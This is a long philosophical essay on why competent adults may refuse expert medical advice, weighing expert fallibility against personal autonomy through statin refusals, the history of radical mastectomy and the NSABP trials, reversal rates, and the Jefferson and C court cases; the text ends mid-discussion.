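# Expert error and personal autonomy as reasons to protect the refusal of expert advice

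## Two reasons to let people refuse expert advice

Medical ethics today, and the law in countries such as the United States and England, let an adult refuse treatment that doctors recommend, even when it would probably help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the requirement of informed consent became dominant only during the twentieth century, replacing an ethos in which patients trusted the doctor to know best. The older view is supported by an argument that goes back to Plato, who held that a sick man must go to the physician and, by the same logic, that people who want to be governed should go to those able to govern. Many people readily reject the political claim, but the medical one is harder to reject because doctors do know more about medicine than nearly all of their patients.

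Suppose a doctor recommends a statin, a daily pill that lowers cholesterol and with it the risk of heart attack and stroke, to a 55-year-old woman with diabetes. She feels fine, already takes four other pills, and says no. Such refusals are common. Mass General Brigham's *Timely initiation of statins for diabetes reduces heart attack and stroke* describes a study of 7,239 patients with diabetes who all eventually took a statin; 17.7% of them declined it at first. The study itself, *Impact of Statin Nonacceptance on Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients With Diabetes*, reports that 8.5% of the patients who delayed had a heart attack or stroke over ten years, compared with 6.4% of those who started at once. The researchers used existing medical records and did not assign anyone to delay, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. If delay explains all of it, about 48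 people have to start promptly to prevent one of them from having a heart attack or stroke within ten years.

Nobody will force this woman to take the statin. One reason is that the doctor might be wrong about statins or about her. The other is that her body and her life are her own, so she may refuse even if the doctor is right.

Both reasons support a *refusal right*, a competent adult's claim that nobody treat or compel them against their will for their own good. A competent person has *capacity*, the legal ability to make the particular decision, and a refusal made without it is not binding. The right does not extend to endangering others, so a hospital may insist on isolating a patient with infectious tuberculosis. To *override* a refusal is to act on the expert's judgment despite it. The *fallibility rationale* for refusal rights is that the expert, or whoever enforces the expert's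 advice, may be wrong. The *autonomy rationale* is that we should respect a person's authority over their own life, whether or not they choose well. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, ground the right in self-rule. An autonomous person decides whether other people may do things to his body, so he can refuse a treatment his doctor thinks would benefit him.

### Both arguments in Mill

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill used both reasons in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin distinguishes two arguments for this principle.

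The more prominent argument is about knowledge. Mill thought that even the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and cares more about how things turn out. Outsiders have to work from "general presumptions", which may be "altogether wrong" and, even when correct, "are as likely as not to be misapplied to individual cases". In the statin case, the presumption is that people with diabetes do better on the drug. That could be false, or it could be true on average but false of this woman, if she is one of the few who react badly. Mill concluded that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly and in the wrong place."

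That is an empirical claim, and Mill's critics challenged it as one. Dworkin cites the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, who saw no proof that most adults know their own interests so well that compulsion could never serve them. He also cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought a century later that people had largely stopped believing the claim. Mill himself made exceptions when he wrote about government intervention more generally. In one, he trusted individual judgment much less when someone decides irrevocably now what will be best for them at some distant date, with no experience to go on. Many refusals of treatment look like decisions of that kind. Dworkin concludes that the argument from knowledge creates a fairly weak presumption against interference.

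Yet Mill allowed no exceptions to his ban, although he allowed them even to the rules against lying and breaking promises. Dworkin explains this with the second line of reasoning. Mill wrote that a man's way of laying out his existence is best "because it is his own mode", and that it need not be the best in itself. On Dworkin's reading, being able to choose is good whether or not one chooses wisely, and coercing people for their own good denies their standing as independent agents. Sunstein (2017), in *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism*, notes that the argument holds even for people who choose poorly. DeGrazia and Millum quote the philosopher Joel Feinberg to the same effect: "There must be a right to err, to be mistaken, to decide foolishly". A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds may accept that the blood would save her life, so it is hard to defend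 her refusal by saying that the doctors may be wrong about the medicine.

The second argument also has a limit, which Mill saw. He would not let a person sell himself into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that justifies letting him decide what to do with himself. Dworkin draws on this to justify some paternalism, wherever interference preserves a wider range of freedom for the person concerned. A refusal that leads to death also ends all later choices, so this exception could cover many cases. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson 1980) defends Mill's ban on paternalism against both Dworkin and Feinberg. Feinberg would have allowed the state to step in when a self-harming choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is.

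Mill made a further claim that is easy to confuse with these two. In the third chapter of *On Liberty* he likens the mental and moral powers to muscles, which grow only with use, so people who never decide for themselves get worse at deciding. That is a reason not to override even a foolish refusal, but it depends on the refusal's effects, which vary. A refusal that kills the patient cannot improve their judgment, and people can practise on smaller matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* offers a stronger version, in which exercising one's capacity to deliberate is itself a principal part of a good life. Anyone who bypasses that capacity therefore removes some of the good they meant to deliver. On this reading, which conflicts with Dworkin's, Mill does not value liberty for its own sake. The reading makes helping people against their will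 much harder than it looks, but it may still leave Mill with no objection to the cases where the help works.

### Wrong advice and misused power

One reason to protect refusal is that the expert may be wrong in the case at hand. Even if the advice is good, a standing power to override refusals may do harm, because someone has to hold that power and decide when to use it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Mill, he worried both that well-meaning rulers misjudge what is good for citizens and that self-interested rulers will use a power meant for helping people to benefit themselves.

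Even if statins would benefit every patient on the doctor's list, a law that let clinics compel treatment would hand the decision to managers with targets to meet, and a later government could extend it to drugs with a much poorer record. Dworkin accepts some paternalism but warns of the "ignorance, ill-will and stupidity" available to lawmakers. He adapts a rule of thumb from criminal law, "better two men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty." He wants the authorities to bear a heavy burden of proof and to use the least restrictive means of achieving their end, however expensive.

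Expert error and the abuse of power to enforce advice call for different remedies. Better science reduces experts' errors, while courts, audits and rights of appeal can restrain abuse, but neither remedy fixes the other problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consent raises the case of doctors who are watched so closely that they cannot mistreat anyone with impunity. Most people think that even these doctors must let the patient decide, and fear of abuse cannot easily explain why.

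### Accuracy in disputed cases

Enforcing expert advice affects only the people who refuse it. The relevant measure for them is *accuracy in disputed cases*, which is how often the expert is right when the person refuses. This can differ greatly from the expert's accuracy across all cases. Suppose an adviser errs in 100 of 10,000 cases, and 200 people refuse the advice, including 50 of those 100. The adviser is right in 99% of all cases but in only 75% of disputed cases.

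| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 9,750 | 50 | 9,800 |
| Person refuses | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

In this example, the adviser is right in 99% of all cases, and 2% of people refuse the advice. The adviser is right in only 75% of the refused cases, so those cases contain half of all the errors. People therefore refuse 50% of the wrong advice but only about 1.5% of the correct advice, which makes a refusal 33 times as likely when the adviser is wrong. The odds that the advice is wrong are 1 to 99 before the person answers and 1 to 3 after a refusal.

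These numbers are invented, and the gap between 99% and 75% is not inevitable. If refusals were unrelated to errors, about two of the 200 refusers would have received mistaken advice, and the adviser would be right in 99% of disputed cases too. If people refused only good advice, the figure would be 100%. The gap depends on whether the people who refuse tend to know, or at least sense, something that the adviser has missed.

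In hospitals, people who question the medical team are sometimes right. England's health service has been introducing a scheme that lets patients, families and staff call in a different team when they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding. It is named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who died of sepsis in 2021 after her family's concerns went unanswered. NHS England's *Martha's Rule* reports that 2,965 of the 4,986 calls about acute deterioration between September 2024 and May 2026 (59%) required changes in treatment. Most of these callers wanted more care rather than to refuse it, and a change in treatment does not prove that the first team made a mistake. Still, a process that relied on the staff's judgment alone would have missed or delayed many of those changes. Second opinions provide similar evidence. In the studies that *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*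 reviews, the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50 to 57% of cases and changed it in 13 to 15%, though the second doctor can be the one who is mistaken. Neither source gives a comparable error rate for patients who raised no objection, so neither can show how much the rates differ.

Statin refusals look different. In *Reasons for non-acceptance of statin therapy by patients at high cardiovascular risk*, Xie, Martin and Turchin (2025) read the records of 505 patients who had declined the drug and found a stated reason for 293. Only 3.4% of the 293 doubted that statins work. Some 19% disliked taking medicines in general, 17% felt that they already took too many, and just over half preferred to try diet and exercise. The last group may have been mistaken about the facts, since their cholesterol came under control no sooner than that of the other refusers. A patient who is tired of pills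 gives her doctor a reason to reconsider whether one more is worth it to her, which is the kind of knowledge Mill had in mind, but no reason to reconsider whether statins prevent heart attacks.

Even 75% accuracy in disputed cases does not settle whether to override refusals. If the adviser's followers forced all 200 refusers to comply, they would help 150 people and harm 50. Counting only benefits and harms, this would be worthwhile unless a wrongful override did more than three times as much damage as a rightful one did good. At 99% accuracy, it would have to do more than 99 times as much. Taken literally, Dworkin's ratio of two men for one would not block the override in either case. So a defence of refusal that relies only on the expert's errors gets weaker as the expert improves, and at some level of accuracy it fails.

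### Supposing that the expert was right

This suggests that we can tell the two rationales apart in real cases by supposing the expert was right and asking what reason remains to respect the refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Mill applies a version of this test to free speech. If censors were wise enough to suppress all false beliefs and no true ones, the argument that censorship hinders the search for truth would give no reason to object to them, but many people still would. The same goes for paternalism that does benefit its target. Mill's explicit arguments, which concern abuse of power and misjudgment of people's good, provide no objection to it in principle.

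The test supposes that the expert was right. An expert can be right about the medicine and wrong about the patient, so the test must suppose that accepting the advice would have served the patient by her own standards, even counting the burden of taking the pills. It must also suppose that everyone had good grounds to know this when she refused. If the doctor's forecast comes true ten years later, that does not show that anyone could have been sure of it on the day she refused, and uncertainty on that day was a good reason to leave the decision with her.

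Suppose the statin would have spared the woman with diabetes a stroke, she would have thought the trade well worth making, and the doctor knew both things when she refused it. The chance of bad advice is then no longer a reason to protect her refusal. Two reasons remain: the danger of giving clinics a power to compel, and her authority over her own life. If courts and inspectors could make that power safe, her authority would be the only reason left.

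## When experts were wrong: radical mastectomy and the record of reversed medical practice

For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer with a larger operation than necessary. William Halsted, an American surgeon, described the radical mastectomy in 1894. He removed the breast, the two chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit, all in one piece. According to *De-escalating breast and axillary surgery in breast cancer*, surgeons performed it on more than 90% of patients until 1970. More than half of the patients developed chronic lymphedema, or lasting swelling, in the arm, and many had a deformed chest or a stiff shoulder.

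Halsted's theory of how cancer spreads made all this look necessary. According to *Breast Cancer Surgery*, he thought the disease moved outward in an orderly way through neighbouring lymph channels, so a surgeon who cut widely and early enough could remove all of it. Five-year survival rose from 13% to 40% after the operation was introduced, but the two groups of patients also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra cutting. The sociologist Montini (1991) notes in *Women's activism for breast cancer informed consent laws* that the original case for the operation rested on reports of a small number of women with advanced cancer.

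Some specialists noticed that larger and larger operations did not seem to lower the death rate. Testing Treatments' *Mutilating surgery* describes their rival theory that breast cancer is a disease of the whole body from the outset, because cancer cells have already spread by the time anyone finds a lump. If so, removing more of the chest would not save these women, and a smaller operation, perhaps with radiation, might work just as well.

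Halsted's theory also made speed important, and surgeons usually did the biopsy and the mastectomy under one anaesthetic. In this "one-step" procedure, the surgeon removed the lump, a pathologist examined a frozen slice of it while the patient slept, and if it was cancer the surgeon removed the breast at once. The patient had signed a form beforehand allowing all of this. A former breast surgeon at Roswell Park, a cancer hospital in Buffalo, recalls that almost every woman put her hand to her chest as soon as she woke up, to find out whether she had cancer.

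### What Rose Kushner refused

Rose Kushner, a journalist in Maryland, found a lump in her breast in June 1974. She read the research at the National Library of Medicine and decided against the one-step procedure. She wanted a surgeon to do the biopsy, wake her up and let her decide what to do next.

Accounts differ on how hard it was for Rose Kushner to arrange a biopsy without an immediate mastectomy. According to Rosenbaum, in *Rose Kushner*, nineteen surgeons refused to sign a contract that allowed the biopsy but forbade them to remove her breast. In *The Other Side of the Knife*, an episode of her podcast, the radiation oncologist Stacy Wentworth says Kushner's own surgeon agreed to stop after the biopsy because he expected the lump to be harmless. When it turned out to be cancer, he rattled the bars of her hospital bed in anger. Wentworth says Kushner called the nineteen surgeons afterwards,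 looking for one who would do less than a radical mastectomy. CancerNetwork's *Breast Cancer Wars* says eighteen surgeons refused before a nineteenth agreed to do the biopsy and wake her, and an article collected in The Cancer Letter's *Rose Kushner* says nine turned her down.

The accounts agree that Kushner refused to let anyone remove her breast before she knew the diagnosis, refused the Halsted operation, and accepted a modified radical mastectomy, which she had at Roswell Park. This operation took the whole breast and the lymph nodes in the armpit but spared the larger chest muscle. According to CancerNetwork, she did not choose a lumpectomy, which removes only the tumour and some tissue around it, because she was against radiation. Kushner therefore accepted most of what the surgeons of her day recommended, but disagreed with them about removing the larger chest muscle, delaying the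 mastectomy by one night, and who would decide.

The surgeons who turned Kushner away declined to operate on her terms, but none of them overrode her refusal. A right to refuse treatment does not oblige any doctor to provide the treatment a patient prefers. A woman with a suspicious lump could therefore avoid the one-step procedure only if she found a willing surgeon or left the lump undiagnosed. Few women had Kushner's persistence or lived near a national medical library. When Kushner heard that autumn that Betty Ford, the president's wife, was going to have the standard operation, she telephoned the White House and begged a speechwriter to ask for a biopsy first. He came back with the answer that "the President has made his decision."

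Kushner had some evidence on her side, though much less than there is now. Montini describes a British trial, begun around 1961, and several other studies published by the early 1970s. None found that smaller operations changed how long women lived. European doctors took this seriously, but most American surgeons did not. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Bernard Fisher, M.D., (Part 1 of 2)*, many of them considered anything less than a radical mastectomy to be malpractice. Wentworth plays a recording of Jerome Urban, a leading surgeon in New York, who granted that the patient had a free choice but added that "it's like a child having a free choice to eat sugar candy".

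### The trials

Bernard Fisher, a surgeon in Pittsburgh, led a research network called the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project (NSABP). In 1971 he began the B-04 trial, which tested Halsted's theory against the alternative. He and his colleagues reported the final results in *Twenty-five-year follow-up of a randomized trial comparing radical mastectomy, total mastectomy* (2002).

The trial assigned women to operations at random. Doctors could feel no sign of cancer in the armpit lymph nodes of 1,079 women. About a third of these women had a radical mastectomy. Another group had radiation after a total mastectomy, which removes the breast but leaves the muscles and nodes. The last group had a total mastectomy alone, and surgeons removed the nodes later only if cancer appeared in them. Another 586 women had signs of cancer in the nodes and had either a radical mastectomy or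 a total mastectomy with radiation.

B-06, which started in 1976, tested whether women needed to lose the breast at all. It compared total mastectomy, lumpectomy alone and lumpectomy with radiation in women whose tumours were no more than 4 cm across. According to Santiago's summary of the design in *Twenty-Year Follow-up of a Randomized Trial Comparing Total Mastectomy, Lumpectomy* (2002), surgeons removed armpit lymph nodes in all three groups, and women with cancer in the nodes also received chemotherapy. Fisher's group enrolled 2,163 women and had the data to analyse 1,851 of them for *Twenty-year follow-up of a randomized trial comparing total mastectomy, lumpectomy* (2002).

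For each comparison, the table gives the hazard ratio for death, which is the death rate after the smaller treatment divided by the rate after the larger one. A ratio of 1 means that women died at the same rate after both treatments.

| Trial | Smaller treatment | Larger treatment | Hazard ratio for death (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-04, nodes felt normal | Total mastectomy and radiation | Radical mastectomy | 1.08 (0.91 to 1.28) |
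| B-04, nodes felt normal | Total mastectomy alone | Radical mastectomy | 1.03 (0.87 to 1.23) |
| B-04, signs of cancer in nodes | Total mastectomy and radiation | Radical mastectomy | 1.06 (0.89 to 1.27) |
| B-06 | Lumpectomy alone | Total mastectomy | 1.05 (0.90 to 1.23) |
| B-06 | Lumpectomy and radiation | Total mastectomy | 0.97 (0.83 to 1.14) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The disease was often fatal whatever the surgeons did. Wiki Journal Club's *NSABP B-04* gives 25-year survival as 14% in both groups among the women in B-04 with signs of cancer in the nodes.

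B-04's findings on lymph nodes are especially strong evidence against Halsted. When surgeons did radical mastectomies on women whose nodes felt normal, they found cancer in the nodes of about 40%. Because the trial assigned treatments at random, roughly 40% of the women who kept their nodes must have had cancer in them too. On Halsted's theory, leaving it there should have led to more deaths. But *Progress in Local Treatment of Breast Cancer* reports that less than half that proportion of the women who had neither node removal nor radiation later developed visible cancer in the armpit, and that this group as a whole lived about as long as the others.

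The trials do not prove that the operations are exactly equal. Fisher's group wrote that B-04 could not exclude differences of a few percentage points, and the first interval in the table is compatible with a death rate 28% higher after the smaller treatment. A surgeon in 1975 could correctly have said that the radical operation might still save a few women, though no one had shown that it did. He would have had to weigh that possibility against a swollen arm for more than half of his patients.

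Cancer came back in the same breast in 39.2% of the women who had lumpectomy without radiation, compared with 14.3% of those who had lumpectomy with radiation. About one in ten of the women assigned to lumpectomy turned out to have tumour at the edge of the removed tissue and went on to have a mastectomy. A woman who refused both mastectomy and radiation therefore took a real risk, though not mainly a risk of dying.

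Roger Poisson, a Montreal surgeon who had recruited almost a fifth of the patients in B-06, turned out to have falsified some of his records. Fisher's group repeated the analysis without his hospital's patients and reached the same conclusion. An independent trial in Milan had also found that women lived as long after breast-conserving treatment as after mastectomy.

B-04 did not include the modified radical mastectomy that Kushner had. That operation removes more than a total mastectomy and less than a radical one, so it would be surprising if it did worse than both. The mastectomy in B-06, which took the breast and armpit nodes but left the chest muscles, was much the same as hers, and women lived no longer after it than after a lumpectomy. Fisher first announced B-04's results in the autumn of 1974, a few months after Kushner found her lump. She was right about the Halsted operation, but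 when she refused it, neither she nor the surgeons could have known who was right, and only the surgeons claimed to know.

### How refusals helped and hindered the research

Patients who refused the standard operation gave some surgeons a reason to try something else. Oliver Cope, a Harvard surgeon, wrote in 1970 that he began experimenting with lumpectomy and radiotherapy because two of his patients had refused a radical mastectomy in the 1950s. Montini also quotes the surgeon Susan Love, who in 1985 credited lumpectomy to women who told their doctors to find another way to treat them. Love leaves out the researchers in Europe and Canada who had been studying smaller operations since the 1940s, but Cope was giving a firsthand account of why he changed his own practice.

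Refusing the one-step procedure helped research in a more practical way. In that procedure, the surgeon did the biopsy and, if it showed cancer, removed the breast before the woman woke up, so no one could ask her to join a trial of breast cancer surgery after her diagnosis. Wentworth points out that when women insisted on time between the biopsy and the operation, doctors could ask them to take part in studies such as B-06. In 1979 the National Institutes of Health convened a panel to advise doctors on early breast cancer. The panel, whose only member who was not a doctor was Kushner, recommended abandoning both the Halsted operation and the one-step procedure.

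Strong preferences also made the operations harder to test. A randomised trial needs people who will let chance choose their treatment, so it cannot enrol a woman who insists on either a lumpectomy or a radical mastectomy. Testing Treatments reports that some doctors firmly believed in one approach or the other and patients clamoured for one or the other, which long delayed the evidence. B-06 took from 1976 to 1984 to enrol its patients. If every woman in America had insisted on choosing her own operation when B-04 began in 1971, surgeons might have given up the Halsted operation sooner, but Fisher could not have completed the trial, and the next theory of cancer surgery might have gone untested for as long as Halsted's did.

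Refusals helped correct the error by making some surgeons doubt the operation and by making room for trials. But the trials succeeded because thousands of other women agreed to have their treatment decided at random.

### How often standard practice turns out to be wrong

Radical mastectomy might be an exception. To find out, researchers have counted *medical reversals*, established practices that a later and better study finds no better than doing less or than what they replaced.

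Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, reviewed ten years of original articles in one leading medical journal. Of the 1,344 articles about a medical practice, 363 tested something that doctors were already doing. Of these, 146 (40%) showed that the established practice was no better than a lesser one, 138 (38%) confirmed the practice, and the other 79 did neither.

Two later counts, by overlapping teams, used several journals and found lower rates. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals in 3,017 randomised trials, or 13%. The rate was 24% among the 1,644 trials that tested established practices; the rest tested new practices, which could not be reversed. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021)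 covered only cancer journals and found 64 reversals in 495 trials of established practices, or 13%. Doctors had been using the typical reversed cancer treatment for at least nine years.

The 40% is not the chance that a doctor's advice is wrong, because researchers don't choose which practices to test at random. A randomised trial is expensive, and it is ethical only when there is real doubt about which treatment is better, so the practices that get tested tend to be the doubtful ones. Nobody runs a trial of setting broken legs, for example. Editors may also prefer to publish a trial that overturns common practice rather than one that confirms it.

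A made-up example shows how much selective testing can inflate the reversal rate. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, 100 of them useless. Researchers are good at spotting the weak ones, so they test half of the useless practices but only one in twelve of the useful ones. They run 50 trials of useless practices and 75 of useful ones. If every trial is accurate, 40% will end in a reversal, the same share that Prasad and colleagues found, even though only 10% of the practices are useless.

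Other biases lead to an undercount of useless practices. Haslam and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of negative trials never appear in the literature, and some useless practices will never be tested in a trial. The researchers do not put a number on the true rate, and I would not either. The number of practices is also a poor measure of how many patients get bad advice, because a rare eye operation counts as much as a pill that millions of people take.

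Some reversed practices were harmful, while others were just no better than the alternative. Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe a trial of tight stockings that nurses put on stroke patients to prevent blood clots. About 10% of patients developed clots with or without the stockings, but 5% of those who wore them had problems such as side effects, against 1% of the others. Another trial they describe compared surgery for a torn knee cartilage with physical therapy in people who also had arthritis. After six months, the two groups could move about equally well. A patient who refused this surgery and had physical therapy instead would have lost nothing on average, but this doesn't mean that the surgery would have harmed her.

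The advice to have a radical mastectomy was wrong for nearly everyone who received it, but most reversals are less clear-cut. A treatment that doesn't benefit the average patient may still help a particular group, as happened with two lung cancer drugs, erlotinib and gefitinib. Haslam and colleagues recount that later trials found no survival advantage in patients generally, but researchers then worked out that the patients who responded had certain genetic changes in their tumours. Someone with those changes who refused the drugs because of the trial results would have made a mistake.

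### Harm from medical care

People who distrust doctors often cite a different set of numbers, those on *iatrogenic harm*. This is harm caused by medical care itself, such as a bad reaction to a drug, an infection caught in hospital or an injury during surgery.

Bates, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care*, reviewed the records of 2,809 admissions to eleven Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. They found at least one harmful event in 23.6% of the admissions, and judged about a quarter of the events preventable. Most of the events were not serious, but seven patients died from them, and the reviewers thought that better care would have prevented one of those deaths.

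Estimates of how many Americans die from medical error each year differ by a factor of more than ten. Makary and Daniel (2016), in *Medical error—the third leading cause of death in the US*, put the number at about 250,000. They took death rates from a handful of earlier studies and applied them to all 35 million American hospital admissions. Rodwin, Bilan and colleagues (2020), in *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients*, pooled eight studies in which doctors reviewed the records of patients who had died and judged whether each death was preventable. They estimated about 22,000 preventable deaths a year, only about 7,000 of them among patients otherwise expected to live more than three months.

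The dispute is mostly about what counts as a death from error. Hospital patients are often very ill, and when one receives the wrong dose and dies two days later, the reviewer has to guess what would have happened with the right dose. Applying rates from small samples to the whole country then multiplies any mistake in those guesses. The lower figure seems more credible to me because the researchers started from deaths and reviewed each one, but it still depends on the judgment of reviewers who often disagree.

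Even a perfect count would not measure how often doctors give bad advice, because a patient can die from a complication of an operation that was her best chance, and a nurse can give the wrong dose of a drug that the doctor was right to recommend. Someone deciding whether to refuse a treatment needs to know how people fare with it, complications included, compared with how they fare without it.

### What happens to people who refuse

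Individual stories can support either side. Babette Rosmond, a writer in New York, refused an immediate radical mastectomy in 1971 and wanted three weeks to explore her options. Her surgeon replied that in three weeks she might be dead, according to Lerner's *The Trailblazer Who Ensured Women With Breast Cancer Had a Choice*. Rosmond had a lumpectomy and lived to be 80. Kushner's cancer returned in 1982. She refused aggressive chemotherapy, which she called "the Halstead Radical of the 1980s", took the hormone-blocking drug tamoxifen instead, and died of breast cancer in 1990. Neither outcome shows what would have happened if the woman had accepted the treatment she refused, since many women died after lumpectomies and many would have died after chemotherapy.

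Studies of larger groups mostly find that patients who refuse treatment do worse. The statin patients with diabetes who delayed the drug had somewhat more heart attacks and strokes than those who started at once. The gap is larger for breast cancer. In *Patients' Refusal of Surgery Strongly Impairs Breast Cancer Survival*, Verkooijen, Fioretta and colleagues (2005) used Geneva's cancer registry to find 70 women who had refused all surgery, among more than 5,000 whose cancer had not spread to distant organs. Five years later, 72% of the refusers had not died of breast cancer, compared with 87% of the women who had surgery. The refusers were older and had larger tumours, but after adjusting for such differences, the researchers still estimated that refusing doubled the risk of dying from the disease.

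Some patients choose alternative medicine instead. *Use of Alternative Medicine for Cancer and Its Impact on Survival* (Johnson, Park and colleagues, 2018) compared 281 people from an American database who had used alternative medicine and no standard treatment with 560 similar patients who had standard treatment. All had breast, prostate, lung or colorectal cancer. After five years, 55% of the alternative medicine group were alive, compared with 78% of the others. Over the whole study, the alternative medicine group died at two and a half times the rate of the others, and at more than five times the rate among breast cancer patients. There was no significant difference for prostate cancer, which often grows slowly.

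Patients also refuse care by leaving the hospital against medical advice. *Increased Risk of Mortality and Readmission among Patients Discharged Against Medical Advice* (Southern, Nahvi and Arnsten, 2012) compared about 3,500 such departures from a New York hospital system with planned discharges. Patients who left against advice had about twice the odds of dying within 30 days and were much more likely to be readmitted.

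These people chose for themselves whether to refuse, and those who refuse differ from those who accept. Someone who leaves hospital early may be homeless, addicted to a drug that the ward does not provide, or worried about a child at home, and each of these can affect survival whether or not the person stays. Adjustment removes only recorded differences. In the alternative medicine study, some biases probably made alternative medicine look better than it is instead. The people who chose it were on average younger and healthier at the start, and the database recorded only their first treatment, so some of them may have had surgery or chemotherapy later.

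I think confounding could easily account for a good part of the hospital result and some of the Geneva result, which rests on only 70 women. It is much less likely to explain a fivefold death rate in breast cancer, and we know from other evidence that removing an early tumour works. Still, these studies mostly measure deaths, and a woman of 79 who refuses surgery may care more about spending her remaining time at home than about living longer. A higher death rate among refusers shows that the doctors were right about survival, but not that surgery was the right choice for her.

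### From error rates to disputed cases

Neither the reversal studies nor the studies of refusers measure how accurate expert advice is in disputed cases. Reversal studies count practices whether or not anyone refused them. Studies of refusers do cover disputed cases, but they compare people who refused with other people who accepted, and we need to know how the refusers themselves would have fared if they had accepted.

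The history of radical mastectomy shows that people can be right to refuse expert advice even when they know nothing that their adviser has missed. The surgeons were wrong about the operation itself, so they were wrong about both the women who accepted it and those who refused. When a whole profession shares a mistake, even someone who refuses out of fear alone makes the right choice, and another member asked for a second opinion will probably repeat the mistake.

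Surgeons at the time would have put their accuracy in disputed cases close to 100%, but they had only their confidence to go on, because for decades nobody had done the study that could show otherwise. This is a strong argument against letting experts override refusals based on their own estimate of how often they are right. The argument is much weaker where someone has measured the benefit properly. B-06 itself gives a woman with early breast cancer good reason to believe a doctor who recommends radiation after a lumpectomy, at least if she wants to avoid a recurrence.

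It also matters what the person does instead. Kushner turned down one operation for a slightly smaller one that some specialists already preferred, and Rosmond found a surgeon who was already doing lumpectomies. The women in Geneva turned down surgery altogether. All of them refused what their doctors recommended, but the claim that a patient needs the Halsted operation is different from the claim that she needs the tumour removed, and in 1974 only the second was well founded. A figure for how often doctors are right when patients refuse would have to count these two kinds of refusal separately. Combining them would make Kushner look reckless, or make refusing all treatment look as reasonable as her choice.

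## Two forecasts of death that did not come true: Jessie Mae Jefferson and the patient C

The surgeons who insisted on Halsted's operation were wrong about a treatment, but doctors can also understand a condition well and still be wrong about what will happen to one patient. In January 1981 a county hospital in Georgia went to court over Jessie Mae Jefferson, who was 39 weeks pregnant and refused a caesarean. Her doctor had diagnosed complete placenta previa, in which the placenta lies between the baby and the birth canal. The Supreme Court of Georgia's *Jefferson v. Griffin Spalding County Hospital Authority* (1981) reprints the trial judge's orders, which include the doctor's forecast. The doctor predicted that if Jefferson attempted a vaginal delivery, the child was 99% certain to die and her own chance of surviving was no better than 50%. If she had a caesarean before labour began, both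 would almost certainly live.

Jefferson and her husband, a minister, refused on religious grounds. They believed that the Lord had healed her body and that whatever happened to the child would be the Lord's will. On Thursday, January 22, the judge authorised the hospital to operate if she came in to give birth, but did not order her to come. The next day the state asked for custody of the unborn child. The judge granted it and ordered Jefferson to have another ultrasound, followed by a caesarean if the placenta was still in the way. That evening the state's highest court refused to suspend the order.

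A footnote to the court's published opinions quotes a newspaper report that a third scan, on Friday night, showed that the placenta had moved, "a most unusual occurrence". Andrews, a law professor, writes in *Doctors Do Not Always Know Best* (1994) that Jefferson escaped from the hospital and gave birth naturally to a healthy baby. The escape is hard to reconcile with the scan, which had removed the court's reason for ordering surgery, but the accounts agree that she gave birth naturally. A Georgia medical journal titled its article on the case "Mother Nature Reverses on Appeal".

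The doctor had called it "virtually impossible" that the placenta would clear the birth canal in time. Either he was wrong about that, or the earlier scans had shown the placenta in the wrong place. His 99% applied to a vaginal delivery with the placenta in the way, which Jefferson never had, so her baby's survival is not evidence about how dangerous complete placenta previa is. But the judge needed to know the chance that this child would die. That depended on whether the scans were right and whether the placenta would stay where it was, and the doctor treated both as nearly certain.

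### The man who kept his foot

Twelve years later, an English surgeon made a less extreme forecast about a man known in the law reports as C. C was 68, had chronic paranoid schizophrenia and had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. In September 1993 he developed gangrene in his foot. According to *The Right to Choose* (1994), a commentary on the case, the surgeon thought C would die very soon unless his leg was amputated below the knee. The surgeon put C's chance of surviving without amputation at 15% at best, and the risk of dying from the amputation at 15%. C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one".

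C did accept antibiotics and a smaller operation to remove the dead tissue, which ended the immediate danger. The hospital still would not promise never to amputate, so C asked the High Court for an injunction. Mr Justice Thorpe heard the case at the hospital and ruled for C that October. His test, described in The Independent's *Law Report* (1993), was whether the patient could take in and retain the information about the treatment, believe it, and weigh it to reach a choice. Thorpe accepted that schizophrenia had impaired C's general capacity, but nobody had shown that C failed to understand what the amputation was for and what refusing it might mean. He forbade the hospital to amputate, then or later, without C's written consent.

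The surgeon took C's side. He had known many patients who refused amputation, and he would not operate on an unwilling one, however wrong the choice looked. C's psychiatrist, who had known him for years, opposed him. According to The Conversation's *Meet the man who gave you the right to say no*, she feared that respecting his wishes would condemn a vulnerable man to die unnecessarily. C still had some delusions, including that he was a great doctor. Soon after the case he left Broadmoor for a psychiatric hostel, where he lived with both legs until he died of a cause other than gangrene.

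### What one survival proves

C's survival is weak evidence that his surgeon was wrong. An outcome with a 15% chance happens about one time in seven, so C may have been lucky. If his true chance of surviving was 50%, the surgeon's estimate was badly wrong, but even then C's survival was only about three times as likely as the surgeon thought.

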